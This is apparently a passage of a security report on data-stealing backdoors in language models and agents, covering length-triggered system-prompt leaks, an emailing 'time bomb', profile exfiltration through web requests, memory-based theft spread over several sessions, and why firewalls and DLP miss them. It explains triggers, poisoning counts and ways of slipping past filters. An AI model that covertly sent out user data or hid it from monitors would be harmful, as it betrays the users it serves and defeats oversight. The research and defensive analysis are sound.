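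The trigger is the number of tokens, so every word in a triggering message can be harmless. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions other backdoors that don't use a fixed trigger phrase, which respond to the model being fine-tuned or to several small strings scattered across a conversation. Unlike the scattered strings, a length trigger doesn't require the user to type anything the attacker chose.

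### How a model senses length

A transformer works by comparing tokens with one another. Without information about their order, it couldn't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Designers therefore build each token's position into the comparison.

Many current models do this by rotation. Suppose the model represents each token as an arrow on a flat surface. Before comparing the tokens at positions m and n, it turns the first arrow by m·θ and the second by n·θ, where θ is a fixed angle. If the arrows have lengths |q| and |k| and started at an angle φ to each other, the comparison gives

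score = |q|·|k|·cos(φ + (m − n)·θ)

Only the distance m − n appears in the result, so the same two tokens get the same score at positions 2 and 5 as at positions 102 and 105. A real model uses many such arrows for each token, with different values of θ.

The distances between tokens still show how long the input is. In a text of 50 tokens, the last token is 49 places from the first, and in a text of 100 tokens it is 99. A model can learn to act on that difference.

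Wen and colleagues confirmed this with a model they had trained to sort news stories by topic but to answer "World" for any story of 90 tokens or more. They fed it stories of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every position kept the distances between tokens the same, and the model still answered "World" 24.2% of the time, about the share of stories that were world news. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding blank padding that the model ignores had no effect.

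Models also keep track of length for harmless reasons. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The model keeps an internal count of the characters since the last line break and starts a new line when the next word won't fit. When the researchers altered this count, they changed whether the model broke the line. The count is approximate, and a simple readout from an early layer was typically off by about five characters.

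Poisoned training doesn't have to teach a model to measure length. Wen and colleagues could easily read length from the early layers of both a clean model and a backdoored one. The signal weakened towards the output in the clean model but stayed at full strength through the last layer in the backdoored one.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

On the news-sorting task, 90 poisoned examples made the backdoor work on 91% of triggering inputs on average. The standard training set for this task also had 3,000 clean examples. With more poisoned examples, the success rate approached 100%, and it stayed close to 100% across versions of Google's Gemma model with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Accuracy on short news stories hardly changed, but the backdoor lowered accuracy on a harder test of general knowledge by about 5.6 percentage points.

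Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives 90 as the number of examples the attack needs, but that figure is for making a model mislabel news stories. Leaking data is more complicated, and Pallakonda's credential-stealing agent needed at least 750 examples, so a leak triggered by conversation length may well need more than 90.

Ordinary training data contains some long texts with correct answers, which contradict the backdoor and weaken it but don't remove it. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition, the success rate of a backdoor set to fire at one exact length dropped to 78%, but one set to fire at any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time.

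### Reciting the operator's hidden instructions

The first of the two leaks exposes the system prompt, which users don't normally see. A system prompt may describe how a company makes decisions or name its internal systems. The insurer's might specify when the assistant should pass a claim to a fraud investigator.

Wen and colleagues trained a model to recite its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words. They then tested it with system prompts that had not appeared in training. It recited them correctly in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65, and 100% at 67. Whenever it started to recite, it gave the right text.

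The rate climbs over several tokens because the model has trouble distinguishing neighbouring positions and so doesn't learn a sharp boundary. Some leaks came four tokens early. An attacker can sharpen the boundary with more training examples, but the backdoor then fires less reliably.

The model had learned to copy whatever instructions it currently has, not just the prompts in the poisoned data. It could even recite system prompts made of random characters, though with somewhat more copying errors. Zhang's query-stealing backdoor had failed on random strings, but this model only has to copy a string that is already in its context.

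An attacker with black-box access can collect the instructions by sending one message of the right length. But with a threshold this low, many ordinary customers would also receive a copy, and someone would soon complain.

### The time bomb

In the second leak, which Wen and colleagues call a time bomb, the attacker never has to contact the model. Each message and reply adds to the context until an ordinary conversation passes the length threshold. The model then produces a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker.

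Suppose the insurer's assistant can send emails, so that customers can ask it for claim forms. Its system prompt takes up 100 tokens, a typical customer message 60, and a typical reply 120. After three exchanges, the context holds 100 + 3 × 180 = 640 tokens, and the customer's fourth message brings it to 700. By then the customer has probably given a name, a policy number and the reason for a hospital stay, and the model's next reply contains a request to email all of it to an outside address.

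Wen and colleagues simulated such conversations and recorded how often the model made the tool call and how often the call contained the real conversation.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Produced the tool call | Included the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The 75% comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to the high 80s. The test for a successful leak was also lenient, because it compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation, about 4% of a 700-token exchange. The model had clearly begun to copy the right conversation, but it may not have copied all of it.

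Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They warn that the backdoor's reliability depends on the model, the settings that control how it picks each token, the format of its tool calls, and the kinds of conversations people have with it. They don't assume that the surrounding software carries out every tool call. An attacker who poisons a model before release presumably has to guess which tools the victim will connect to it, and a call to a tool that isn't connected would send no data.

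The time bomb shows the waiting stage of an attack more plainly than the earlier cases. Song's, Zhang's and Küchler's attackers all have to come back and send a trigger, but the time bomb releases the data once enough has accumulated. Each message adds data worth stealing and brings the release closer, while a visitor who asks one short question never sets it off. The attacker can't choose the victim or the moment, but needs only a mailbox to receive the results.

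What accumulates is the context of a single conversation, so starting a new chat resets the count, unless the agent also has persistent memory.

Real inputs are often much longer than 700 tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, reports that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025. Programming prompts, which often exceed 20,000 tokens, account for most of that growth. A coding assistant with this backdoor might pass the threshold on its first request, while a customer-service assistant would take a few exchanges.

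### What survives fine-tuning and existing defences

A company that fine-tunes a poisoned model on its own clean data may not fully remove the backdoor. Wen and colleagues planted the system-prompt leak in a model trained on programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories. The leak still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor. Fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor considerably, but an attacker who can send several messages doesn't need it to work every time. This was a single test with one new task, and longer or more varied training might weaken the backdoor further.

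They also tried three existing defences on models that changed their answers at 90 tokens.

A filter that deletes out-of-place words from the input had little effect, as in Li's tests on stolen secrets. With the filter at its strictest setting, the backdoor still worked 90.5% of the time. The filter helped slightly because it shortened the messages from an average of 100 tokens to about 90, which took some of them below the length threshold.

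A scanner that searches for outputs a model is unusually likely to produce found either nothing or an unrelated phrase in the backdoored models. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

The third defence mixes each input with random pieces of other text and checks whether the model's answer varies. A clean model's answer should change as the text changes, but a backdoored model keeps giving the same answer once triggered. Each added piece was about 60 tokens long. When the original input had 65 to 70 tokens, the mixtures were well over the threshold and the answers became almost identical, which exposed the backdoor. But when the input had only 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model's answers varied as much as a clean model's. The defence worked only when it happened to make the input long enough. It would probably miss a backdoor that activates at one exact length, since the added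 text could push the input past that length.

### Testing a model at different lengths

Wen and colleagues point out that a defender who knows about length triggers can test for them by varying a request's length while keeping its meaning constant, and comparing the model's behaviour. The insurer could ask in 50 tokens whether a policy covers hospital treatment abroad, then ask again with enough irrelevant background to reach 500 and 5,000 tokens. The answer should be the same each time. The model has to process the added text, because the blank padding that serving software adds didn't activate the backdoor.

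Some change in a model's behavior as its input grows is normal. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into short problems, between the information and the question. At 30,000 tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion weights could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them had fallen by 24.2%. Performance dropped even when the researchers inserted only blank spaces, which the model still read.

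A gradual loss of accuracy as the conversation grows is weak evidence of a backdoor, but a sudden change within a few tokens is much stronger evidence, particularly if the model starts behaving in a new way, such as reciting its instructions or trying to send an email nobody asked for. Testers should record every tool call the model produces, including those the software blocks. They should also run the same inputs through an unrelated model to see how much decline to expect.

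One clean test doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the backdoor may not fire every time it is triggered. If it fires on 40% of triggering inputs, as the system-prompt leak did after fine-tuning, a single test misses it 60% of the time. The chance that every test misses it falls to about 8% (0.6⁵) with five independent tests and about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) with ten.

If a backdoor activates above a certain input length, the most useful tests are close to the longest input the service accepts, since they exceed any threshold a user could reach. A backdoor tied to an exact length is harder to find, but its boundary is blurred, so testing a nearby length may also trigger it.

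Testers also need to vary the number of messages separately from their length. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that activates at the model's ninth reply, regardless of what the messages say. The model learns to recognise its place in the conversation from the hidden markers between messages. The backdoor worked on 98.1% of the intended replies across four models. On one of them, it activated at the ninth reply at least 96.9% of the time, whether the conversation averaged 1,800 tokens or 3,900. It almost never activated at the eighth, even with 3,800 tokens. The backdoor made the model repeat a fixed sentence or give poorer answers, but it did not steal data.

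A single 5,000-token message would not activate this backdoor, and a dozen very short exchanges might not activate one triggered by length. A thorough test includes both, as well as long conversations with many turns. Lu and colleagues note that an auditor with a fixed budget who runs longer conversations can cover fewer topics. They could nearly disable their backdoor by rewriting the conversation in a format the model wasn't used to, but that also cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test by almost half.

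Testing inputs of different lengths also fails when length is only part of the trigger. Wen and colleagues trained one model to misbehave only when an input was long enough and began with a particular word. Without that word, the model behaves normally at every length, so testers would have to find the word as well.

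## Agents that collect user data in one session and send it in another

A leak triggered by conversation length exposes only what that conversation contains. An agent with persistent memory can also leak data from earlier sessions (separate conversations or tasks).

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents an attack called Back-Reveal, which makes an agent send out its stored profile of the user. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that spreads the theft over several sessions. The agent reads a file in one session, keeps the contents in its memory, and sends them in a later session when it has network access.

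### What an agent's memory contains

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, stores its memory in plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one of these files, MEMORY.md, holds lasting facts and decisions and loads at the start of a session. The model has no other information about earlier sessions beyond what is in such files. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now also remember personal details across sessions, according to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026).

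Sensitive data can end up in an agent's memory without any attack. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives the example of a user who is trying to fix a connection problem and asks the agent to read a project's configuration file and save the key findings for later. The agent then saves the passwords or keys in the file to its permanent notes.

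### How Back-Reveal sends out a profile

In Back-Reveal, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for a particular group. Users download it and connect it to two common tools, one that looks up stored details about the user, such as name, location, contact information and past conversations, and one that makes web requests. The attacker also runs a web server that is made to look like a search or documentation site.

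Suppose a woman who cares for her mother has used such an assistant for several weeks, and its memory now holds her name, town and email address. She asks about the side effects of an Alzheimer's drug whose name is the trigger. The model first looks up her profile, as an assistant without a backdoor might do to tailor its answer. It then makes two web requests at once, a real search for side effects and one that looks like a search but carries her profile to the attacker's server. She gets a useful answer, and a firewall would record two web requests.

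A legitimate search can contain personal details. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use saved memories when it writes a search query. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, ChatGPT may turn a question about nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. By contrast, the details Back-Reveal sends have nothing to do with the question, and they go to a server that the attacker controls.

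Zhang and Pei also describe a livestreamer who performs as an animated character and keeps their real identity secret. An assistant that has helped with the streams for months may hold enough information for an attacker to identify the performer.

### How often Back-Reveal activates

The trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from the chosen field, which can appear anywhere in the question. Zhang and Pei tested three fields: livestreaming, Alzheimer's care, and the study of AI. They used three open models: a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a Mistral model with 12 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion.

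Depending on the model and field, the backdoor activated on 94.3% to 96.6% of triggering questions with one trigger word and 97.9% to 98.8% with five. A trial counted as a success if the model looked up the profile and then sent a request to the attacker's server, so these rates don't measure whether the full profile arrived. All tests ran in an isolated environment with invented users.

Zhang and Pei also gave the models 5,000 general questions without the trigger. A backdoor with a one-word trigger activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, and one with a longer trigger on at most 0.3%. Each false activation still leaks the user's data. These rates apply to users outside the chosen field. They did not report the rate for questions from that field that lack some of the trigger words, where false activations are probably more common.

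The trigger words come up often for people in the chosen field, as Hu's file-path trigger would inside one company. Frequent activation is less likely to expose this backdoor because the user sees a normal answer each time.

The models also remained good assistants. Their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by 0.9%. The attack required 125,000 triggered training examples for each field. An attacker would have trouble slipping that many into another company's dataset, but a publisher that trains the model can use as many as it likes.

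### How a longer conversation reveals more

The attacker's server can also influence what the user says next. Its reply reaches the model as a search result, which the model uses to answer the user. If the reply mentions that the cost of care depends on region and insurance, the model may ask the caregiver where she lives and how her mother is insured. Her answers then become part of the stored data, and the model can send them with its next request.

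The reply also contains other words from the field, which the model tends to repeat in its answer. Those words stay in the context and can activate the backdoor again, even if the caregiver's next message contains no trigger.

Zhang and Pei estimated how much an attacker could learn this way about a user whose profile has ten items, such as age, email address and location. They assumed that each successful turn reveals up to two new items. A user who answers every question would reveal roughly eight of the ten within five turns. If the chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active is 75% at each turn, the estimate drops to about five items. At 50% it is between two and three, and at 25% it is less than one.

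These numbers come from a calculation, not from recorded conversations. It combines the measured activation rate with the rate at which the server's replies reached the model, and treats every turn as an independent attempt. Zhang and Pei call the result for a fully cooperative user an upper bound. Whatever was in memory at the start can still leak even if the user ignores the follow-up questions.

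### A theft in separate steps

Back-Reveal fails if the agent can't read private data and reach the network in the same session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, for example, recommends a limit of this kind to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It says an agent should have no more than two of three abilities "within a session": processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

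Dai and colleagues designed their backdoor for an agent that cannot read files and use the network in the same session. The agent can use its memory in every session, so the backdoor stores the stolen data there between sessions.

They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a type of state machine that George Mealy introduced in 1955. At any moment the machine is in one of a few states. Its current state and the current conditions together determine what it does and which state comes next:

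(s, σ) ↦ (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

Here, s is the current state and σ describes the conditions in the session. The function δ gives the next state, and λ gives the action. In the main version of the attack, σ consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the trigger is present, whether the agent can read files, and whether it can use the network.

| Current state | Condition in this session | Action | Next state |
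|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | No trigger | None | Not started |
| Not started | Trigger present | Write a note in memory | Waiting to collect |
| Waiting to collect | No file access | Leave the note as it is | Waiting to collect |
| Waiting to collect | File access | Copy the target data into memory and update the note | Waiting to send |
| Waiting to send | No network access | Leave the note and data as they are | Waiting to send |
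| Waiting to send | Network access | Send the data to the attacker | Finished |

Each session starts with an empty context, so the current state exists only as the note in memory. When a new session starts, the agent software loads the memory into the context, and the note and the available tools together trigger the next step. The attacker's original trigger therefore has to appear only once.

Dai and colleagues trained the model on each step of the attack separately, and no training example contained the whole attack. Of the 1,000 training examples, 800 taught these steps. Pallakonda and colleagues needed a similar number for their credential-stealing agent, which carried out its whole attack in one session.

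The steps are largely independent. When the researchers replaced the training examples for one step (starting, collecting or sending) with harmless ones, the model never performed that step. It still performed the others, although in one case the success rate for starting fell from 95% to 78%. A tester who runs single sessions with an empty memory and no trigger would therefore see none of the attack. To see the agent send data, the tester would first need to put the right note in its memory.

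### The five-session test

Suppose the insurer gives its claims staff an agent built on a model with this backdoor. In some sessions the agent can open claim files, and in others it can use the web. It keeps the same memory across all sessions so that staff don't have to repeat their preferences.

On Monday, an employee pastes in an email that contains the trigger and is supposedly from a customer. The agent writes a short note in its memory and then summarises the email as asked. On Tuesday, it has no access to files, so it leaves the note unchanged and does its normal work. On Wednesday, the employee asks about a claim, and the agent can open files. It copies a customer's details into its memory and changes the note to show that it is ready to send them. On Thursday, it has no network access, so the details stay in its memory. On Friday, the employee asks for information from the web, and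 the agent also sends the customer's details to the attacker.

Dai and colleagues tested the same sequence with invented tasks. The data to steal was a random 20-character string, which the agent had to copy from a file to its memory and then into a request.

They first ran the test with four models in LangChain, a software toolkit for building agents. They put each model through 100 five-session trials with the trigger and 100 without it, and repeated this three times. They then trained two of the models for OpenClaw and ran each set of trials once.

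| Model and software | Correct through session 1 | Correct through session 3 | Complete success | Data sent | Any action without trigger | Tried to send without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, LangChain | 100% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 87.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, LangChain | 95.0% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 74.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, LangChain | 100% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
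| Ministral 3, 14 billion, LangChain | 100% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, OpenClaw | 98% | 89% | 85% | 89% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, OpenClaw | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% | 3% | 2% |

A trial was a complete success only if the agent performed every step in the right order with no extra actions. The rate of complete success ranged from 71.7% to 94.7% in LangChain and was 85% for both models in OpenClaw. The agent sometimes made a mistake but still sent the correct data. The "data sent" column includes those trials, so it better measures the risk to a victim.

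Llama failed most often when collecting the data, while the smaller Qwen model failed most often at the final step in LangChain. When Dai and colleagues tested the collection step separately, with a correct note already in memory, Llama succeeded 96% of the time. It did worse in the full test, perhaps because the notes it wrote were less consistent than the prepared ones. The full test also used settings that made the output more random, which may explain part of the gap.

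The backdoor changed scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. On a simulated shopping task, however, Llama's score fell from 55.3 to 42.4, while the other three models' scores rose slightly. A company that tested only general knowledge would have missed the drop in Llama's ability to use tools.

### False activations leave notes behind

The false-activation rates in the table are for whole trials of five sessions, so they aren't directly comparable with Back-Reveal's rates for single questions. A rate of 7.3%, the highest in LangChain, may sound low, but an agent in daily use runs many sessions. If the rate stayed the same and each group of five sessions were independent, the chance of at least one false activation in 100 sessions would be

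1 − (1 − 0.073)²⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Most false activations in LangChain did not involve an attempt to send anything. The agent had instead written part of the attack's data or state to its memory. In OpenClaw, where memory is a readable text file, a user who opened the file might find an entry that nobody had asked for.

An owner who thought to check the same file could see a successful theft in progress, because the stolen data is stored there as text, possibly for weeks. In the earlier attacks on fine-tuned models, the stolen data is stored in the weights, where nobody can read it directly.

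### More complicated plans

Dai and colleagues built three other versions to test whether the method could handle more complicated plans. One version could collect the data from emails when files weren't available, and it completed its plan in 74% to 99% of trials.

Another version, which took seven sessions, checked whether a stolen record was still current before sending it and fetched a new copy if it wasn't. The two models with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 90% and 91% of trials, but the smaller Qwen model succeeded in only 26%. More than half of its trials failed in the first session, so the longer plan explains only some of its failures.

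In the last version, the agent sent a report to the attacker once it had seen three signs of trouble at a company, in any order: negative earnings, negative cash flow and a halt in supplies. This worked in 97% to 100% of trials, probably because the agent had all the tools it needed in every session and never had to decide whether to wait.

### Who supplies the trigger

Users activate Back-Reveal's backdoor without knowing it when they ask about their work or their problems. The attacker chooses which group of people to target when publishing the model, and anyone in that group may activate the backdoor many times a day. As with the leak triggered by conversation length, the attacker doesn't have to contact the victim's agent first, but does need a server to receive the data.

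The backdoor by Dai and colleagues needs one planted input, after which the attacker does nothing more. This input could be part of a user's request or of something the agent reads, such as a web page. In their tests, they put the trigger, a random five-character string, in the user's first message. They did not test whether a trigger in an email or web page would work as reliably.

A planted trigger lets the attacker target a particular company if the company uses the model and the attacker can get a message to its agent. The trigger is also less likely to appear by accident than a common technical term. Back-Reveal can reach far more people, but each request it sends is another chance for someone to discover the attacker's server.

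### What happens when the permissions are different

Back-Reveal needs an agent that can read stored user details and send a request to any web address in the same session. Zhang and Pei argue that agents people assemble from open models commonly have both abilities. One reason is that agent software often asks the user to approve a tool rather than each request. A user who approves web searches may never see the addresses the model contacts.

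If the software allows requests only to approved addresses, it blocks the request that would send out the profile. The user might not notice, since the real search would still return its results. An agent that searches only an offline collection of documents is also less exposed. If the memory holds no profile, the first request can leak little, although the user may reveal more during the conversation.

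The backdoor by Dai and colleagues instead requires that the agent can write to its memory and that the software automatically loads that memory in later sessions. If the agent never gets access to files, the note stays in memory and the agent steals nothing. If it gets access to files but never to the network, the stolen data stays in memory too. The attack also fails if sessions with network access use a separate memory, because the agent then has nothing to send. A company that separates private data from outbound network access therefore has to treat the memory as private data.

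Like the time bomb, both attacks depend on which tools the agent has and how it calls them. Dai and colleagues made a new training set for OpenClaw, so their results don't show that a backdoor trained for one kind of agent software works in another.

OpenClaw's current rules could interrupt the attack at the first step. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the software marks MEMORY.md as untrusted and stops loading it automatically if the agent edits it after reading network content during the same request. If the trigger came from a web page and the agent then added its note to MEMORY.md, the next session would start without the file.

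The rule would probably not have stopped the sequence that Dai and colleagues tested, because their trigger arrived in the user's own message. It would probably have allowed the collection step too, since reading a local file doesn't make later edits untrusted, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*. The rule protects memory from outside content, on the assumption that the model itself can be trusted.

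It could still stop the attack by accident. Suppose that, while the stolen data is waiting to be sent, a user asks the agent to look something up on the web and save the result in MEMORY.md. That edit would make the whole file untrusted, including the attacker's note. The backdoored model could still open the file with a memory tool, but it was trained to act on a note that is already in its context.

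Routine memory maintenance might also disrupt an attack that waits a long time before sending the data. By default, OpenClaw regularly reorganises its memory in the background, merging duplicates and removing entries that newer ones have replaced. It also loads a shortened version of the file when the file gets too long. Dai and colleagues turned off background tasks for their test, and each waiting period lasted only one session, so their results don't show how often the note and the data would survive weeks of normal use.

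### Planted memories in agents with a clean model

An attacker can also misuse persistent memory without a backdoored model. Das and colleagues tested one such attack, Trojan Hippo, on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, which the agent reads and saves in its memory. The instructions have no visible effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The agent then emails the user's message to the attacker.

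The attack succeeded up to 85% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. A planted entry can therefore stay effective across many sessions, at least in the memory systems that Das and colleagues tested. Their entry contained readable instructions that an ordinary model would follow, whereas the note in the cross-session backdoor affects only a model trained to respond to it.

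The difference matters when a company cleans up after an attack. Replacing the model removes the backdoors of Zhang and Pei and of Dai and colleagues, but leaves any data already copied into memory. A new model would not necessarily stop Trojan Hippo, because it may follow the same planted instructions. Erasing the memory removes those instructions and any stolen data waiting to be sent, but a backdoored model could still start again the next time it encountered its trigger.

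## What firewalls and data-loss prevention could see in the six cases

In most of the six cases, a firewall would have recorded ordinary traffic, and data-loss prevention (DLP) would either have found nothing it could recognise or not have been set up to read the relevant content. The table below favours the defender by assuming that the firewall logs every connection in and out and that DLP can read everything that leaves the model, including chat replies and tool calls. A company whose DLP scans only email and shared files would see less.

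Three of the cases have two rows each, because they include two attacks that release data in different ways.

| Attack | Where the data waits | Who supplies the trigger | How the data leaves | What a firewall would log | What DLP could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Weights | The attacker | Replies | One visitor sending about 10,000 small images per stolen face | One word per reply |
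| Pretrained weights: data traps | Weights | Nobody, if the attacker can read the weights | The published model file | A model upload by staff | Millions of numbers |
| Pretrained weights: query stealing | Weights | The attacker | Replies | Thousands of chat requests | Customers' messages, mixed with invented ones |
| Model code | Weights | The attacker | Replies | About one chat request per secret | Keys and phone numbers, in plain text or disguised |
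| Computation graph | The batch | The attacker | A reply | Two visitors chatting at the same time | A genuine reply to another customer |
| Conversation length: system prompt | Context | Anyone who sends a long enough message | A reply | One chat request | The operator's instructions, word for word |
| Conversation length: time bomb | Context | The user, by continuing to chat | A tool call | A connection to the company's usual mail server | An email containing the conversation |
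| Agent: Back-Reveal | Persistent memory | The user, by asking about a chosen subject | A tool call | A web request to an unfamiliar server | The user's profile, encoded in a web address |
| Agent: theft over several sessions | Persistent memory | The attacker, once | A tool call | A request to an unfamiliar server | The stolen data inside the request |

Five of the nine attacks release the data in a reply to someone's own request. Only the two attacks on an agent's memory contact a server that the company has no other reason to use.

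### The trigger takes effect inside the model

A firewall examines traffic entering and leaving the model, and DLP examines text at the same two points. The backdoor acts between them, while the model is combining its input with its weights, and neither control can observe those calculations.

Inspecting the input may reveal very little. When Wen and colleagues activated their length backdoor by changing only the position numbers, a filter that read every word of the input would have found no difference.

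If an operator knows a trigger, a web application firewall can block it like any other attack signature. But the operator would usually learn the trigger only by investigating a leak. Some triggers are also too common to block. To stop Back-Reveal in an assistant for Alzheimer's caregivers, the firewall would have to reject questions about a widely prescribed drug.

The collection stage is equally hard to observe. In the attacks through training code, pretrained weights and model code, private data moves from the training files into a model on the same machine, without crossing the network. DLP on that machine could record the training program opening the customers' letters, but a normal training run opens them too.

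In the computation-graph attack, one user's data reaches another user's row in the processor's memory. Küchler and colleagues point out that this might also defeat systems that keep data secret from the server's operator, such as processors that run programs in a sealed area, or cryptographic methods that let several parties compute on data together. These systems protect a computation from outsiders, but this leak happens within the computation.

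### A reply uses a connection that the operator has allowed

The insurer's firewall has to let strangers reach the chat page and receive its replies. A reply containing a stolen policy number goes out under the same rule as one about opening hours. If the firewall doesn't decrypt the traffic, it can't read either one.

Strict isolation during training doesn't change this. Song and colleagues describe a proposed cloud service that would let one party run a secret training program on another party's data. The program's only output would be a trained model. The service could enforce this rule perfectly and still release the stolen data, because the data would be inside the model.

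In the model-code attack by Li and colleagues, too, the firewall is strictest during training, when the attack does not need a connection.

A firewall can notice how many requests a visitor sends, and a limit would slow some attacks considerably. Suppose the insurer allowed each visitor 1,000 requests a day:

- Extracting one face with Song's method would take ten days, and all 17 faces would take 170 days.
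- The query-stealing attack would need 15 days to collect the 15,000 replies that contained about 40% of the fine-tuning queries.
- The model-code attack could recover about 850 secrets on the first day.
- The computation-graph attack needs only one request, if it arrives at the same time as a customer's.

An attacker could also divide the requests among several accounts.

Tool calls can use approved connections too. The time bomb sends its email through the mail service the assistant normally uses, and Back-Reveal uses a web tool that the user has already approved. Zhang and Pei add that agent software often shortens web addresses on screen, and that even detailed logs may omit the full request. The user and the administrator are least likely to see the part of the address that contains the profile.

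### Content rules recognise only some forms of data

Some of the attacks release data in a form that pattern rules, fingerprints and file labels all miss.

Each reply from Song's gender classifier is one word. The stolen photograph is spread across a sequence of 10,000 replies, and only someone who knows which images produced them can reconstruct it. DLP that checks each reply separately therefore cannot detect the photograph.

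The data traps are no easier to detect with these tools. When Feng and Tramèr recovered a photograph through queries, the model returned only classification scores. If the victim publishes the model instead, DLP can inspect the file, but the file contains only weights. A fingerprint of the original photograph would match neither the scores nor the file.

A language model can return stolen text in readable form, but the attacker may be able to disguise it. In the model-code attack, the malicious code writes the text that the model will memorise, so it can disguise each key first, as Li and colleagues did to get past Llama Guard. Back-Reveal also encodes the user's profile before sending it. DLP could flag every encoded string in a web address, but Zhang and Pei expect this to cause many false alarms, because ordinary programs encode data for legitimate reasons.

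In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take short secrets from their context and hide them in sentences that look natural rather than encoded, leaving no readable copy for a content rule to match.

A summary can also get past a fingerprint. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a test in which a customised version of ChatGPT acted as a doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. DLP might have recognised the patient's name. But the assessment was new text, so a fingerprint of the laboratory report would probably not have matched it, even though it may be more sensitive than the report.

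Much private information has no fixed pattern. In a sample conversation that Zhang and Pei use to illustrate Back-Reveal, a caregiver mentions living in Portland, the mother's insurance, a brother in another state, working hours and an email address. A standard pattern rule would flag the email address but not the rest, although together these facts describe a particular family quite closely.

### What DLP on replies could catch

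Many of the attacks, at least as researchers tested them, release their data in plain text, which is the strongest evidence against dismissing firewalls and DLP. DLP can recognise a card number in a chatbot's reply as easily as in an email, if it is set up to read the replies. A company could probably have stopped six of the nine attacks as tested by using DLP on replies and tool calls and setting strict rules for outgoing connections. The exceptions are the training-code attack, the data traps and the computation-graph attack.

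The system-prompt leak would be the easiest to catch because the operator knows the prompt and can store a fingerprint of it. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as successful only when the reply contained the exact system prompt, so a single fingerprint could have matched every successful leak in their test.

The query-stealing attack also repeats text the company already has. The insurer could fingerprint all the letters it used for fine-tuning and block any reply that reproduced one. Every query the attack recovered word for word would have matched. Very short queries would cause false alarms, since a sentence such as "How do I make a claim?" may appear in a harmless reply. The insurer would also have to load the letters into the DLP system before putting the model online, which it might not think to do if it regarded them only as training data.

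DLP software is more likely to catch the model-code attack if the attacker doesn't disguise the secrets. The malicious code finds secrets with rules much like those in DLP software, so a DLP rule for a given type of key should recognise one that reaches the reply in plain text. The rule might do better than Llama Guard because it matches the form of a key instead of the meaning of the text. Neither is likely to work well once the attacker has changed that form.

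The time bomb sends the conversation by email, and DLP has long inspected outgoing email. The message would contain the customer's name and policy number in plain text. But the insurer's assistant also has good reasons to email such details to customers at outside addresses. A rule that blocked all such emails would stop the assistant from doing its job, so the DLP system would have to check whether the address belonged to that customer.

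This problem is harder in the computation-graph attack, because the customer and the stranger receive the same reply, and it contains nothing the customer shouldn't see. A content rule can't block the theft without also blocking the customer's answer. To tell the two apart, the software would need to identify each visitor and the records that belong to them, which it can't do on a public chat page where nobody logs in.

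DLP has a better chance of catching the leak when the attacker steers the model into repeating the customer's question. Küchler and colleagues tested this on two models besides Gemma. With the most effective settings, a Qwen model repeated the full prompt in every test and Apertus did so in 99% of them. If the customer had typed a policy number, the reply would contain it. An insurer whose assistant never needs to state policy numbers could block every reply that included one, regardless of who asked.

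These judgements are based on how DLP rules work, because the experiments on the six cases tested other kinds of filter. Zhang and Pei, for example, used NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard to check the search results returned to the agent for malicious instructions. The table shows how often the attacker's text passed both an initial relevance check and the filter.

| What the attacker's server returned | NeMo Guardrails | LLM Guard |
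|---|---|---|
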